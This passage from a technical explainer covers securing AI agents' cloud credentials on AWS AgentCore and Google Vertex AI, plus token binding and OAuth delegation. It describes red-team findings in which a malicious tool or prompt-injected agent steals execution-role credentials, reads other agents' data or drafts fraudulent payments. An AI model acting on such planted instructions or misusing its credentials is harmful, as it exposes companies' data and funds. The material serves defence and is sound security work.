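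The change is less complete for AgentCore's tools. Unit 42 reports that the Browser and Code Interpreter accept both versions by default, although customers who had not used AgentCore before 14 February get only the newer one. The version matters little for the Code Interpreter, because programs running in it can satisfy either one. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports that someone who controls an AgentCore browser session can also obtain the role's credentials despite the session-token requirement.

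BeyondTrust was mainly concerned with people who already have some access to a company's AWS account. One permission lets its holder run commands with full administrative control in the same microVM as the agent. The holder can read the execution role's credentials without sending the model a request, so instructions to the model and filters on its output can't prevent this. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll invoices could use these credentials to obtain them if the agent's role has access. The method works on agents that authenticate callers through AWS's permission system, but not on those that require a JSON Web Token. BeyondTrust recommends denying the permission to everyone in the organisation except approved users, and notes that AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore grants it.

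In August 2026 AWS added a second way to run agents, called Instances, which places them on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account. Several agents can share a machine, and each receives credentials for its own role. But AgentCore doesn't isolate those credentials, and AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that any code on the machine can read all of them. If the invoice agent shared a machine with an agent that books travel, a manipulated travel agent could use the invoice agent's credentials to read the invoices. AWS advises customers not to run agents in the same session if they need different permissions.

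### Google Vertex AI

The weakness in Google's equivalent service, Vertex AI Agent Engine, was instead that the default identity had too many permissions. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described a test in which researchers built an agent with a tool designed to reveal the agent's credentials and deployed it in a controlled environment. When someone called the agent, the tool obtained the credentials of a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can access a customer's resources.

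These credentials let the researchers read all the data in the customer project's Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. If the invoice agent ran in the same project as the company's personnel files and backups, it could have read those too, even though none of its tasks involve them. The credentials also gave the researchers access to some of Google's own resources. They downloaded restricted software images that Vertex AI is built from and discovered others. They also found files that referred to internal storage, but they could not open that storage.

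The credentials were also valid for a wide range of Google APIs, including those for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow that range. Using them to access a company's email would have required a separate permission, which Google doesn't grant by default. Unit 42 still considers the range a structural weakness, because if an administrator later granted such a permission, nothing else would prevent that access.

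Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It recommended that customers replace the default service agent with a dedicated account that has only the permissions their agent needs. Google has also changed the deployment process, and the researchers' original code may no longer work. It confirmed that other controls prevent the service agent from altering production images, so an attacker could not have used the credentials to tamper with other customers' agents. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default permissions.

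The test began with a malicious agent, so it does not show that an attacker could have taken over a legitimate one through its input. It is most relevant to companies that install agents or components written by strangers, and Unit 42 warns that developers now share ready-made agents freely. A session token would have made no difference, because the tool ran inside the agent's environment. An account with fewer permissions would have limited what the tool could read.

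### Taking away the credential or the route to it

The most effective defence for a code interpreter is to give it no IAM role. BeyondTrust notes that AgentCore's Code Interpreter and Browser can run without one, so the microVM has no credentials to leak. For the invoice agent, the harness could use its own role to download a spreadsheet and pass the contents to the interpreter, which needs no cloud access to add up the figures. If it had a network connection, the interpreter could still leak that spreadsheet, but not the rest of the document store.

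This defence doesn't cover the agent's main program, because AgentCore requires a role for its Runtime and its managed harness. A developer may also attach a role to an interpreter by accident. An experimental version of AWS's deployment library created a new role whenever the developer didn't specify one. Such a role may have few permissions at first, but somebody can add more later without noticing that programs running in the interpreter can use them.

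Some companies give an interpreter a powerful role because they expect its network restrictions to contain it. Unit 42 found that AgentCore's sandbox mode, which AWS had described as completely isolated, let data out. AWS now describes the mode as having limited external access, and recommends placing the interpreter in a customer-controlled private network when full isolation is necessary. Even if a program can't send the role's credentials out, it can use the role from inside the sandbox. In Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, many calls to AWS services from the sandbox failed, but several storage operations succeeded. Sonrai concludes that anyone allowed to invoke a custom interpreter effectively has its role.

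Another approach is to leave the role in place and block access to the metadata service. The service is on by default. On an ordinary AWS machine, the customer can switch it off, according to AWS's *InstanceMetadataOptionsRequest*. This stops the credential leak, but the harness then needs another source of cloud credentials, such as federation, and the SPIRE agent loses access to the signed document that identifies the machine. A company that relies on that document could instead use the hop limit or a firewall rule to block the service for containers, while leaving it on for programs running directly on the machine.

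Blocking the route inside a single microVM is harder, because the harness needs the metadata service and shares the microVM with the tools. The company can make its fetch tool refuse local addresses. AWS recommends auditing every network tool for this, partly because each AgentCore microVM also contains a local server that manages the session, and a program that reaches it may be able to disrupt the session or run commands in it. Restricting the fetch tool doesn't stop a program that the model writes and runs in the same microVM, because that program can send requests without using the tool.

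AWS also recommends running containers under an account without administrative rights. This limits what an attacker can change after exploiting a flaw in the agent, but on its own it doesn't hide the role's credentials, which any code in the microVM can access.

### Separate identities and narrower roles

If several containers share a machine, the company can give each container its own cloud identity instead of the machine's. The major cloud providers support this for Kubernetes through workload identity federation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies the method to agents and assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's choices. Each agent gets its own service account. Code that the model writes runs in a separate sandbox with no service-account token and normally no connection to outside networks.

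For the invoice agent, the harness would then run in a pod that can obtain the agent's role, and the interpreter in a pod that can't. A manipulated model could still send the harness a request to read an invoice, but a program in the interpreter would find no credential to copy. They need separate pods because containers in the same pod share a service account. The company must also block the sandbox's access to the machine's metadata service. Otherwise the program could obtain the machine's role, which may be more powerful than the agent's.

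Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape its sandbox and reach other pods' credentials. Podala Narasimha recommends a stronger barrier, either a substitute kernel that handles the sandbox's requests or a small virtual machine for each pod. The design combines existing components, and the paper reports no measurements of how often it stops attacks or how much it slows agents down. Issuing separate identities isn't enough by itself. In AgentCore Instances, each agent has its own credentials, but its neighbours can read them.

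A narrower role limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials, though it does not prevent the theft. This helps against every route in the table above, including a hostile agent. BeyondTrust says a thief should gain nothing that the role could not already do. Google's advice to replace the default service agent follows the same principle. AWS warns that the policies its AgentCore command-line tool generates are too broad for production, so a company that deploys the invoice agent with the standard tools has to write a narrower role itself.

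Even a carefully written role usually covers everything the agent might need in any session. To address this, AWS added session context keys in October 2026, as listed in its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A single policy can now restrict each session to its own data, even though all the sessions use the same role. If the company stored each clerk's invoices separately, a credential from one clerk's session would no longer give access to the other clerks' invoices. The feature is available only on the newer version of the AgentCore platform, and the company must organise its data so that a policy can separate one session's files from another's.

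In all these designs, a thief can normally use the credential from another computer until it expires. Binding the credential to a key that the thief can't copy would prevent this, and a gateway could keep the credential out of the agent's environment.

### What the logs record

After a theft, a company can use logs to identify which role to shut down, but the default logs omit much of what an investigator would need. According to BeyondTrust, CloudTrail, the AWS service that records account activity, logs by default when somebody creates an AgentCore resource, but not when somebody runs a command in one. To record that a command was run, a customer has to enable another category of events. These include the caller, time, network address and resource, but not the command itself.

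The content is in other logs, which differ by product:

| AgentCore resource | What the logs contain |
|---|---|
| Runtime and managed harness | Commands that users submit, in a log AWS creates automatically |
| Code Interpreter | Submitted code and its output, but only after the customer sets up a log |
| Browser | Session information, but nothing about what happened inside the session |

If a program prints the role's credentials, the Code Interpreter's log stores them as part of the output. Anyone who can read the log can then use the credentials until they expire, so the company should restrict access to the log as it would to the credentials.

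A company can also search what users and applications send to the agent. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* raises an alert when a prompt appears to target credentials or the metadata service. The rule needs the agent's application logs, and Elastic warns that it can also match legitimate discussion of these subjects. A developer who asks an agent to explain AWS's metadata service might trigger it. The rule would be less useful against an instruction hidden in an invoice if the harness reads the file through a tool and the log contains only the clerk's original request.

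Elastic also recommends watching for use of the execution role outside the agent's runtime. This is probably the more reliable signal, because the invoice agent should never read the document store from an unfamiliar network. But this check can't detect a thief who uses the credential from inside the microVM, where the requests look like the agent's own. On AgentCore Instances, an agent that the customer runs with elevated privileges can also stop the programs that collect its logs. The agent can't tamper with CloudTrail in the same way, because CloudTrail runs outside the machine.

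## Can a stolen credential be made useless to the thief?

An issuer can make a stolen credential useless on another computer by tying it to a private key that the thief doesn't have.

Suppose the payment service replaces its API keys with OAuth. The invoice agent now gets an access token for the payment service from an authorisation server and sends the token with each request to draft a payment. An attacker finds the token in a log and presents it from another machine.

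### An ordinary bearer token

The payment service checks that the authorisation server signed the token, that it hasn't expired, that it names the payment service as its audience, and that it permits drafting payments. The thief's copy passes every check because it is identical to the agent's, and the service drafts the payment.

If nobody revokes a stolen token, the thief can use it until it expires. A token with lifetime *L*, stolen at time *a* after its issue, works for another *L* − *a*. Some services issue tokens that last an hour, while SPIRE's JWT-SVIDs last five minutes by default.

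| When the thief copies the token | Time left on a one-hour token | Time left on a five-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after issue | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| After 4 minutes | 56 minutes | 1 minute |
| After 10 minutes | 50 minutes | None |
| Average, if every moment is equally likely | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

A thief who sends ten requests a second can make 36,000 requests with a one-hour token and 3,000 with a five-minute token. If the token is for the document store, 3,000 requests might still be enough to download most of the company's recent invoices.

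A short lifetime helps most when the thief finds the token late. A token found in yesterday's log has already expired, whether it lasted an hour or five minutes. A short lifetime helps least against an attacker who can keep reading the agent's tokens, because that attacker can copy each new one. If this access lasts for a time *D* and each token lasts for a time *L*, the total exposure is up to *D* + *L*. Six hours of access therefore gives up to seven hours of exposure with one-hour tokens, and up to six hours and five minutes with five-minute tokens. The thief may also have exchanged a token for a longer-lived credential, as the cloud's token service allows with a JWT-SVID.

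Shortening token lifetimes from one hour to five minutes means the agent needs at least 288 tokens a day instead of 24, and it loses access sooner if the authorisation server fails.

### A token bound to a certificate

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), tie the token to the certificate the agent uses for mutual TLS:

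1. The harness connects to the authorisation server with its certificate *C* and proves that it holds the matching private key.
2. The authorisation server issues a token that contains H(*C*), a hash of the certificate.
3. The harness connects to the payment service with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The payment service takes the certificate from the connection, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the token.

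If the thief connects with their own certificate, its hash won't match, and the payment service must refuse the request with a 401 ("Unauthorized") error. A copy of the agent's certificate doesn't help without the private key.

The payment service doesn't need to check who issued the certificate. A matching hash shows that the party presenting the token holds the same key as the party that obtained it. The authorisation server is responsible for establishing that this party is the invoice agent.

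Each token is bound to one particular certificate, so the agent needs a new token whenever it changes certificates. SPIRE replaces an X.509-SVID after about 30 minutes by default, so an agent that always uses the newest certificate would have to replace its one-hour tokens about halfway through their lifetime. The payment service also has to ask for a certificate before it sees the token, because the two sides exchange certificates while setting up the connection. Campbell and colleagues expect most services to require certificates for every request to an address, or to use a separate address for clients that have them.

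### A token used with DPoP

Client certificates are awkward for some software, especially applications that run in a web browser. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), put the proof in the request instead of the connection. The harness generates a key pair, *sk* and *pk*, and the authorisation server issues a token tied to H(*pk*). For every request, the harness then signs a new proof:

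*s* = Sign(*sk*, (method, address, time, identifier, H(token)))

The method is the type of request, such as reading or submitting data, and the identifier is a random value unique to each proof. The harness sends the token, *s*, *pk* and the signed fields. The payment service verifies the signature with *pk* and checks that *pk* is the key the token is bound to. It also checks that the proof is recent and that the method, address and token hash match the request.

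If the thief sends the token without a proof, the payment service refuses it with a 401 error. The thief can generate a key pair and sign a proof with it, and the signature will be valid, but the public key won't match the token.

DPoP also limits what a dishonest service can do with the tokens it receives. The invoice agent shows its token to each service it uses, and one of them could try to use the token at another. Restricting each token to one audience would also prevent this, but Fett and colleagues say that many deployments have found that too cumbersome. With DPoP, the dishonest service receives a valid proof along with the token, but the proof contains that service's address, so other services reject it.

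This protection works only if the payment service enforces the binding. A service that supports both kinds of token must reject a DPoP token presented as a plain bearer token, without a proof. A service that has never implemented DPoP would probably ignore the key binding and accept the token. This lets a company upgrade its services one at a time, but a stolen token still works at any service it hasn't upgraded.

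The following table shows what happens when the thief presents stolen material from another machine:

| What the thief has copied | Bearer token | Certificate-bound token | DPoP token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| A complete recent request | Accepted | Rejected | Possibly accepted for the same method and address, for seconds or minutes |
| The token and the agent's private key | Accepted | Accepted until the token expires | Accepted until the token expires |

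### Binding the agent's name to a key

Certificate binding and DPoP protect the agent's permissions, but the JWT-SVID that proves its identity is a bearer token and needs protection too. The IETF's WIMSE group is developing a replacement, the Workload Identity Token (WIT). *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines the WIT as a signed token that contains the workload's identifier, its public key and an expiry time, typically some hours ahead. A workload must never use it as a bearer token. SPIFFE has its own version, the WIT-SVID, according to Kasselman and colleagues.

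To use a WIT, the agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key. It can do so with a Workload Proof Token (WPT), which Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, describe as a short-lived token that the workload signs itself. It contains these claims:

| Claim | Content | Misuse it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `aud` | The address of the request, or another value agreed for the recipient | Sending the proof to a different service |
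| `exp` | An expiry time seconds or minutes ahead | Using the proof later |
| `jti` | A random unique identifier | Using the proof twice |
| `wth` | A hash of the WIT | Combining the proof with a different WIT |
| `tth` and `oth` | Hashes of any other tokens in the request that describe the user or the task | Substituting another user's token |

The accounting database would first verify the WIT with the public keys of the agent's trust domain. It would then use *pk* from the WIT to verify the signature on the WPT, and compare the WPT's claims with the request. Suppose the request also contains a token showing that the agent is working for a clerk who isn't allowed to see payroll data. If someone replaced that token with a payroll manager's, its hash would not match the one in the WPT, and the database would reject the request.

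The draft of 27 August 2026 moved the WPT into the Authorization header, where a bearer token would normally go. A request can have only one such header, so an agent can't send both. Campbell and Schwenkschuster intended this, because a service that also accepted a bearer token as proof of the caller's identity would be no safer than one that accepted only bearer tokens. Both WIMSE documents are still drafts, and the group revised the one on credentials as recently as 30 October.

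### Why a signed request survives a proxy

If a load balancer or other gateway terminates the agent's mutual TLS connection, the database never receives the agent's certificate. The gateway could pass on the certificate's details, but the database would have to rely on the gateway to report them accurately, and RFC 8705 doesn't specify how to pass them on securely.

A WPT, like a DPoP proof, is part of the request, so the gateway can forward it unchanged and the database can verify the agent's signature itself. If the gateway rewrites addresses, the company has to configure which values of `aud` the database accepts. The database must not take its own name from the incoming request, because an attacker could forge that name to make the database accept a proof meant for another service.

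However, the gateway can read everything it forwards. A dishonest gateway could copy the WIT and WPT and send them again, or change parts of the request that the WPT doesn't cover, including the body. In a payment request, the body might contain the amount and the supplier's bank details. Campbell and Schwenkschuster state that the WPT doesn't protect against an actively malicious intermediary.

HTTP Message Signatures, the other method WIMSE offers for requests, cover more than a WPT. The workload signs selected parts of the request with the key in its WIT. According to Kasselman and colleagues, these must include a hash of the body, so the payment service would detect a changed amount. The service can also sign its response. But a signature protects only the parts it covers. For example, one standard field contains the request's path but not the server's name, so the workload has to sign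 the name separately to protect it. The added complexity is probably worthwhile for a payment, but a WPT may be enough for reading a supplier's address over a network the company controls.

### What an attacker can still replay

A thief who captures a DPoP proof or a WPT together with its token can try to send both again before the proof expires. The recipient can block this by recording the unique identifier of each proof it accepts and refusing duplicates. This is easy on one server, but a busy service may have dozens of servers that don't share these records. A proof that one server has already accepted could then work at another, particularly if the attacker can influence which server receives the request.

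If the harness logs complete requests, anyone who reads the log quickly enough may find a usable proof. The WPT draft therefore forbids software from logging these tokens by default.

DPoP is also weak against an attacker who controls the agent only briefly. The harness puts the time into each proof, so the attacker could have it sign proofs dated in the future, copy them and use them after losing access. The service would then be checking only that the sender has a proof, not that it has the key. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and takes them to another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls.

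A service can prevent the use of proofs prepared in advance by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable nonce, which the service supplies and changes from time to time. Nobody can prepare a proof with a nonce that the service hasn't yet issued. Without nonces, a prepared proof still stops working when the access token whose hash it contains expires. Fett and colleagues therefore advise services that don't use nonces to keep access tokens short-lived.

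### Google's certificate-bound tokens

Google already offers bound tokens for AI agents. Google Cloud's Agent Identity feature gives an agent a SPIFFE ID and an X.509 certificate, which is valid for 24 hours and renews automatically. When the agent requests an access token for Google's services, Google binds the token to this certificate. A default policy called Context-Aware Access requires the agent to prove that it holds the certificate's private key whenever it uses the token.

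Google returns a 401 error with the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met" when a thief presents the token from outside the agent's runtime, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. A customer can turn off the Context-Aware Access policy, for instance to let several agents share a token. Google strongly discourages disabling it because that leaves the agent vulnerable to credential theft.

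Google also sells a gateway, still in preview, that controls what agents can connect to. The gateway terminates the agent's mutual TLS connection, so Google has to authenticate the agent again on the other side. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a version of DPoP for this purpose. When a customer deploys an agent, Google creates a key pair for it and includes an encrypted proof in the agent's token. The gateway later obtains a second proof specific to the request, and Google checks that the same private key produced both. Google's platform manages the key and generates the proofs, whereas in ordinary DPoP the client signs its own.

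An agent on Agent Runtime uses Agent Identity only if the developer selects it when creating the agent. Otherwise, the agent runs under a service account or a service agent, the kind of account whose credentials Unit 42 obtained in its Vertex AI test. A bound token would have been useless on another machine, but the hostile tool in that test ran inside the agent's environment, where it could probably have used the token directly.

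Google Cloud calls its bound tokens "unreplayable". This is reasonable if a thief copies only the token, but a thief who also copied the certificate's private key could impersonate the agent until the certificate expired, which could be up to 24 hours, compared with one hour under SPIRE's default. For the WIT, Campbell and colleagues treat a short lifetime as the main defence when both the token and its key leak, since an issuer usually can't revoke such tokens on demand.

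### Using a key without copying it

The company can make the key much harder to copy by keeping it in a TPM or another protected device. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this where the hardware is available but don't require it. The harness must still be able to request signatures, and the device can't tell whether a request comes from the harness or from an attacker controlling it. Binding a token to a key prevents its use outside the workload, but an attacker who controls the workload can still use it there.

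Fett and colleagues describe this limit for web pages where an attacker has inserted code. Even if the code can't export the key, it can request new proofs while the page is running, and the attacker can use them from the victim's device or another machine. The code may also be able to get new tokens issued for the attacker's own key, which would keep working elsewhere after the page closes. Fett and colleagues see no feasible defence within DPoP, so the developer has to keep untrusted code out of the page.

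Protecting the harness's key is harder when the agent has a code interpreter, unless the interpreter runs in a separate sandbox that can't use the key. A manipulated model can cause harm without access to the key. If the model outputs a call to draft a payment to a fraudster, the harness signs the request as usual, and the payment service receives a valid token and a valid proof from the right machine.

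Binding still makes an attack easier to end. An attacker who can use the key but not copy it generally has to keep control of the agent's environment, so the company can cut off most of their access by shutting that environment down. It would also need to revoke any tokens issued to keys it doesn't recognise. A service that doesn't require nonces might still accept proofs the attacker prepared in advance.

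## How does an identified agent receive only the authority its task needs?

Binding a token to a key stops a thief from using the token on another machine, but a manipulated invoice agent can still do whatever its own token permits. After verifying the agent's identity, the company still has to decide how much authority to grant it, on whose behalf it can act, and for how long.

### Acting for itself or for a user

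Every night, the invoice agent might match new invoices against open orders. Nobody asks for these runs, so the agent acts on its own behalf, with permissions the company gave it. In the morning, a clerk might ask it to prepare payments for the invoices in a mailbox. The agent then acts for her, and it shouldn't be able to open anything she couldn't open herself.

If the agent used its own authority for both jobs, it would need access to every mailbox that any of its users might ask about. A clerk who isn't allowed to see payroll data could ask for a summary of the payroll mailbox, and the agent would become a confused deputy. AWS advises using separate credentials for the two jobs and giving an agent's execution role no more privileges than the people and programs that can invoke the agent.

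OAuth has a different procedure, called a grant, for each case. When the agent acts for itself, it can use the client credentials grant. The harness authenticates to the authorisation server and asks for certain permissions, and the server checks its policy and returns an access token. When the agent acts for the clerk, the authorisation code grant brings her into the process:

1. The agent sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants.
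2. The clerk logs in there and approves the request, so the agent never sees her password.
3. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a temporary code.
4. The harness sends the code directly to the server and authenticates as the invoice agent.
5. The server returns an access token that identifies both the clerk and the agent.

In many OAuth systems, the client authenticates with a client secret, a password registered for it in advance. For an agent, this would be another bootstrap secret. Kasselman and colleagues rule out static, long-lived client secrets in both grants. The agent instead authenticates with the credential its platform already gave it, for example by presenting its X.509-SVID over mutual TLS. Someone who intercepts the code in step 3 can't redeem it without the agent's private key.

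The user's identity needs equally good evidence. AgentCore can accept a user ID as a plain string, without asking an identity provider to confirm it. If the company's application copied that string from the browser's request, a clerk could enter a payroll manager's ID and receive the manager's access. For production, AWS recommends a signed token whose issuer, signature and expiry time AgentCore can check.

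### Exchanging the clerk's token

The clerk may be using the company's finance application, which forwards her request and her token to the invoice agent. That token is meant for the agent, so the payment service shouldn't accept it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how the agent can exchange it for one that the payment service will accept.

The harness sends two tokens to the authorisation server. The subject token represents the clerk, and the actor token, which could be a JWT-SVID, represents the agent. The harness also states where it wants to use the new token and which scopes it needs. A scope is a short string that names a kind of operation. Without its time fields, the new token might contain:

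```
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.org/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments.draft"
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the clerk, and the actor (`act`) is the agent using her authority. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, as distinct from impersonation, in which the token identifies only the clerk and the payment service cannot tell the agent from her. If the harness sends only a subject token, impersonation is the only possible result. South reports that agents often impersonate their users today, so nobody can establish afterwards who did what.

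The clerk's token can also contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies who is allowed to act for her. The server can then refuse an exchange requested by the travel agent. This works only if the server authenticates whoever requests the exchange. If it doesn't, anyone who steals the clerk's token can trade it for tokens to other services.

The exchange happens once and creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the clerk's token at 10:05, a payment token the agent obtained at 10:04 normally works until it expires. The exchanged token in Jones and colleagues' example lasts one minute. They also leave the policy to each deployment, so a server can follow the standard and still issue a token with more authority than the task needs.

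### Limits on the service and the payment

An audience limit keeps a service from reusing a token elsewhere. Requesting several audiences at once weakens that limit, because the token server treats the request as covering every requested scope at every requested service. Suppose the harness needs only to read emails and draft payments. If it asks for "read" and "draft" at both the mail server and the payment service, it also gets permission to draft emails and read past payments. Two separate requests would avoid this.

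Even when a token has the right audience, its scope limits the agent's authority only coarsely. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that scopes cover an operation but not the values it operates on. A token with the scope `payments.draft` permits a draft of $18 to a regular supplier and one of $18 million to a stranger, and the payment service cannot determine which one the clerk wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other things that a scope such as `files.read` leaves out, including the purpose of the task, the documents it concerns, who may receive the results and how many times the agent may use the permission.

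Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, let the agent specify the authority it requests in structured fields instead of only naming a scope. The token can then include an amount, a currency and a payee, and the payment service can refuse a draft that doesn't match. This works only if the service can interpret those fields and somebody fills them in correctly.

### Limits that survive inside a service

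The payment service may use separate programs to check the supplier, record the draft and notify the finance staff. If these programs pass the agent's access token to one another, an attacker who finds it in one program's log could use it to start a new payment for a different amount.

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose replacing the access token when a request enters the service. The program that receives the agent's request sends the access token and the request's details to a transaction token service, which returns a signed token that lasts for minutes at most. The signed token identifies the user and contains a unique transaction number and fixed details, such as a draft of $1,800 to supplier 4471. Each program passes this token on unchanged. If an attacker in one program tried to record a draft of $18,000, the next program could compare that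 amount with the signed $1,800 and refuse.

The transaction token's scope must not exceed that of the access token. A program can request a replacement, but the replacement may not widen the permissions or change the user or the transaction number. An attacker inside the company's trust domain can still replay a transaction token until it expires, unless each program records the transaction numbers it has received. The signed details come from the original request, so if a manipulated agent requests a draft to a fraudster, that payment gets a valid transaction token.

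### Limits that cross into another organisation

The invoice agent may need to query a supplier's order system to find out when an order will arrive. The supplier's authorisation server has no record of the clerk or the agent. Issuing the agent an API key would be the simplest solution, but the company would then have a stored secret again.

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to avoid this:

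1. The harness exchanges the clerk's token at the company's own authorisation server for a signed grant addressed to the supplier's server.
2. It presents the grant to the supplier's server, which checks the signature with the company's public key and applies its own policy.
3. The supplier's server returns an access token for the order system.

The grant should name only one recipient. Otherwise, the supplier could present it to a third company and get access in the clerk's name. The company's server can also remove information before signing the grant. In one of the draft's examples, a bank tells a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit but not the type of account.

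The supplier's server shouldn't issue a refresh token, which a client uses to get new access tokens without repeating the whole procedure. A refresh token could let the agent keep its access to the order system after the clerk had logged out of the company's system. This method also requires an arrangement with each supplier in advance. In August 2026, the specification from Schwenkschuster and colleagues was in the queue for publication as a proposed standard, while transaction tokens were still a working-group draft.

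### A broad finance role and a narrow grant

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to prepare payments for the invoices in one mailbox. The company could run the agent under the finance department's general role, or it could issue a grant for this task. For the next hour, the grant would let the agent read that mailbox and draft payments of up to $2,000 each, but not release them.

| What the agent tries to do | Broad finance role | Grant for this task |
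|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice in the chosen mailbox | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the payroll mailbox | Allowed | Refused |
| Draft a payment of $1,800 to a known supplier | Allowed | Allowed |
| Draft a payment of $18,000 | Allowed | Refused |
| Release a payment | Allowed | Refused |
| Draft $1,800 to a fraudster's account | Allowed | Allowed, unless the grant restricts the payees |
| Draft ten payments of $1,800 | Allowed | Allowed, unless the grant limits the total |

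The restriction on releasing payments is probably the most valuable, because a member of staff then sees each draft before any money moves. An attacker can get around the amount limit by repeating requests that stay below it. To stop that, the payment service would have to keep a running total for the task, which a signed token can't do by itself.

The company could limit whom the agent can pay by allowing drafts only to bank accounts already in its supplier database. A manipulated agent could still pay the wrong supplier, or pay the right one twice, but it could no longer draft a payment to an account the attacker had just provided. Someone else would have to handle new suppliers and changed bank details.

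### Wildcard permissions in AgentCore

Broad roles are common because the tools that deploy agents often create them. For example, an AWS starter toolkit sets up an AgentCore agent and its execution role. Unit 42 found that this role covered AgentCore resources throughout the customer's AWS account, not just the agent's own. The permissions used a wildcard, which matches every resource of a given type.

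An attacker who took over one such agent could read or alter the stored memories of every other agent in the account. They could also download the other agents' software images, run programs in any code interpreter and invoke agents with greater privileges. If the company had deployed its travel agent this way, a malicious hotel confirmation could have let an attacker read the invoice agent's past conversations.

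AWS had correctly identified each agent and issued it a genuine temporary credential, but the role behind that credential granted far too many permissions. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, which dates Unit 42's publication to 8 April 2026, classifies the problem as a failure of authorisation design rather than a single bug that AWS could patch.

Unit 42 had reported the roles to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS added a warning to its documentation, but Unit 42 mentions no change to the roles themselves. A company that started with a prototype and never replaced the prototype's role would still be exposed.

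### Combining the user, the agent and the task

When the invoice agent works for the clerk, an action should go ahead only if three limits all allow it: the clerk's own rights, the ceiling the company sets for the agent regardless of who is using it, and the grant for the current task.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives this rule a mathematical form. A scope *S* has four parts: the permitted resources *R*, the permitted types of action *A*, the permitted classes of data *D*, and a set *X* of actions that the agent may not combine. Combining two scopes gives

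*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Here ∩ keeps only what both sets contain, and ∪ keeps everything in either. Permissions can therefore only shrink, while prohibitions can only accumulate. In the invoice case, the resources and actions might be:

| | Resources | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's rights | Invoice mailbox, personnel folder, payment service | Read, draft payments, release payments |
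| Agent's ceiling | Invoice mailbox, contract store, payment service | Read, draft payments, send email |
| Task's grant | Invoice mailbox, payment service | Read, draft payments, release payments |
| Result | Invoice mailbox, payment service | Read, draft payments |

The task's grant mistakenly includes releasing payments, which the clerk is allowed to do, but the agent's ceiling removes that permission. The set *X* could contain a rule against both changing a supplier's bank details and drafting a payment. If any of the three scopes contains this rule, so does the result.

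The rule is only as precise as the list of action types. If the company had a single type, "write to the payment service", for both drafts and releases, the calculation would treat them the same. *Bounded Agents* acknowledges that coarse categories increase this risk.

Conditions such as payment limits can be combined in a similar way. If the clerk may handle payments up to $10,000, the agent up to $5,000 and the task up to $2,000, the lowest limit applies. But a computer can find the narrower of two permissions only if somebody has defined what "narrower" means for them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this definition differs from one field to another, and its model doesn't supply a general one. Sometimes neither permission is narrower, as with "invoices from European suppliers" and "invoices about office equipment", which overlap without either containing the other. A service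 can still require both conditions if it can check each one.

The payment service also needs the identities of both parties to apply such a rule. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) recommends that, for sensitive requests, the service check the subject (the clerk) and the current actor (the agent) as a pair. The clerk may be allowed to draft payments, and the agent may be allowed to work for other clerks but not for her. The draft standardises how a token represents the pair and leaves each organisation to decide which pairs to permit.

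### Chains of agents

The invoice agent might have a second agent check an invoice against a long contract, and the second agent might have a third translate a clause. Each should receive less authority than the one before. The contract checker needs to read one contract but not to draft payments. The translator needs only the text of the clause and perhaps no access to company systems.

With token exchange, the invoice agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token for each helper. The server can enforce the company's policy every time, but it has to be available, and each request adds a delay. South compares this with token formats that let an agent narrow its own token without contacting a server. These formats suit agents that create many short-lived helpers, but the tokens are harder to cancel because no server has a record of all the narrower copies. South suggests limiting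 how many operations each such token allows, to limit the damage if it is cancelled late.

An OAuth token can record the chain of agents behind a request. Under RFC 8693, the token's current actor can contain the previous actor, which can contain the one before that. RFC 8693 treats these earlier actors as informational only and requires services to ignore them when controlling access. The contract store could therefore see that a request had passed through an agent it distrusts, but under the standard it couldn't refuse the request for that reason.

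McGuinness identifies further gaps. There is no standard way to mark whether a subject or actor is a person, an ordinary service or an AI agent. Many systems infer the actor from the OAuth client's ID, which fails when several agents share one client registration. When a server issues a new token, it may copy earlier actors from the old one without authenticating them again.

Several drafts are meant to fill these gaps. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a claim that records each delegation in a form a service can verify cryptographically. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses existing claims to identify the agent and the user throughout a service's internal calls.

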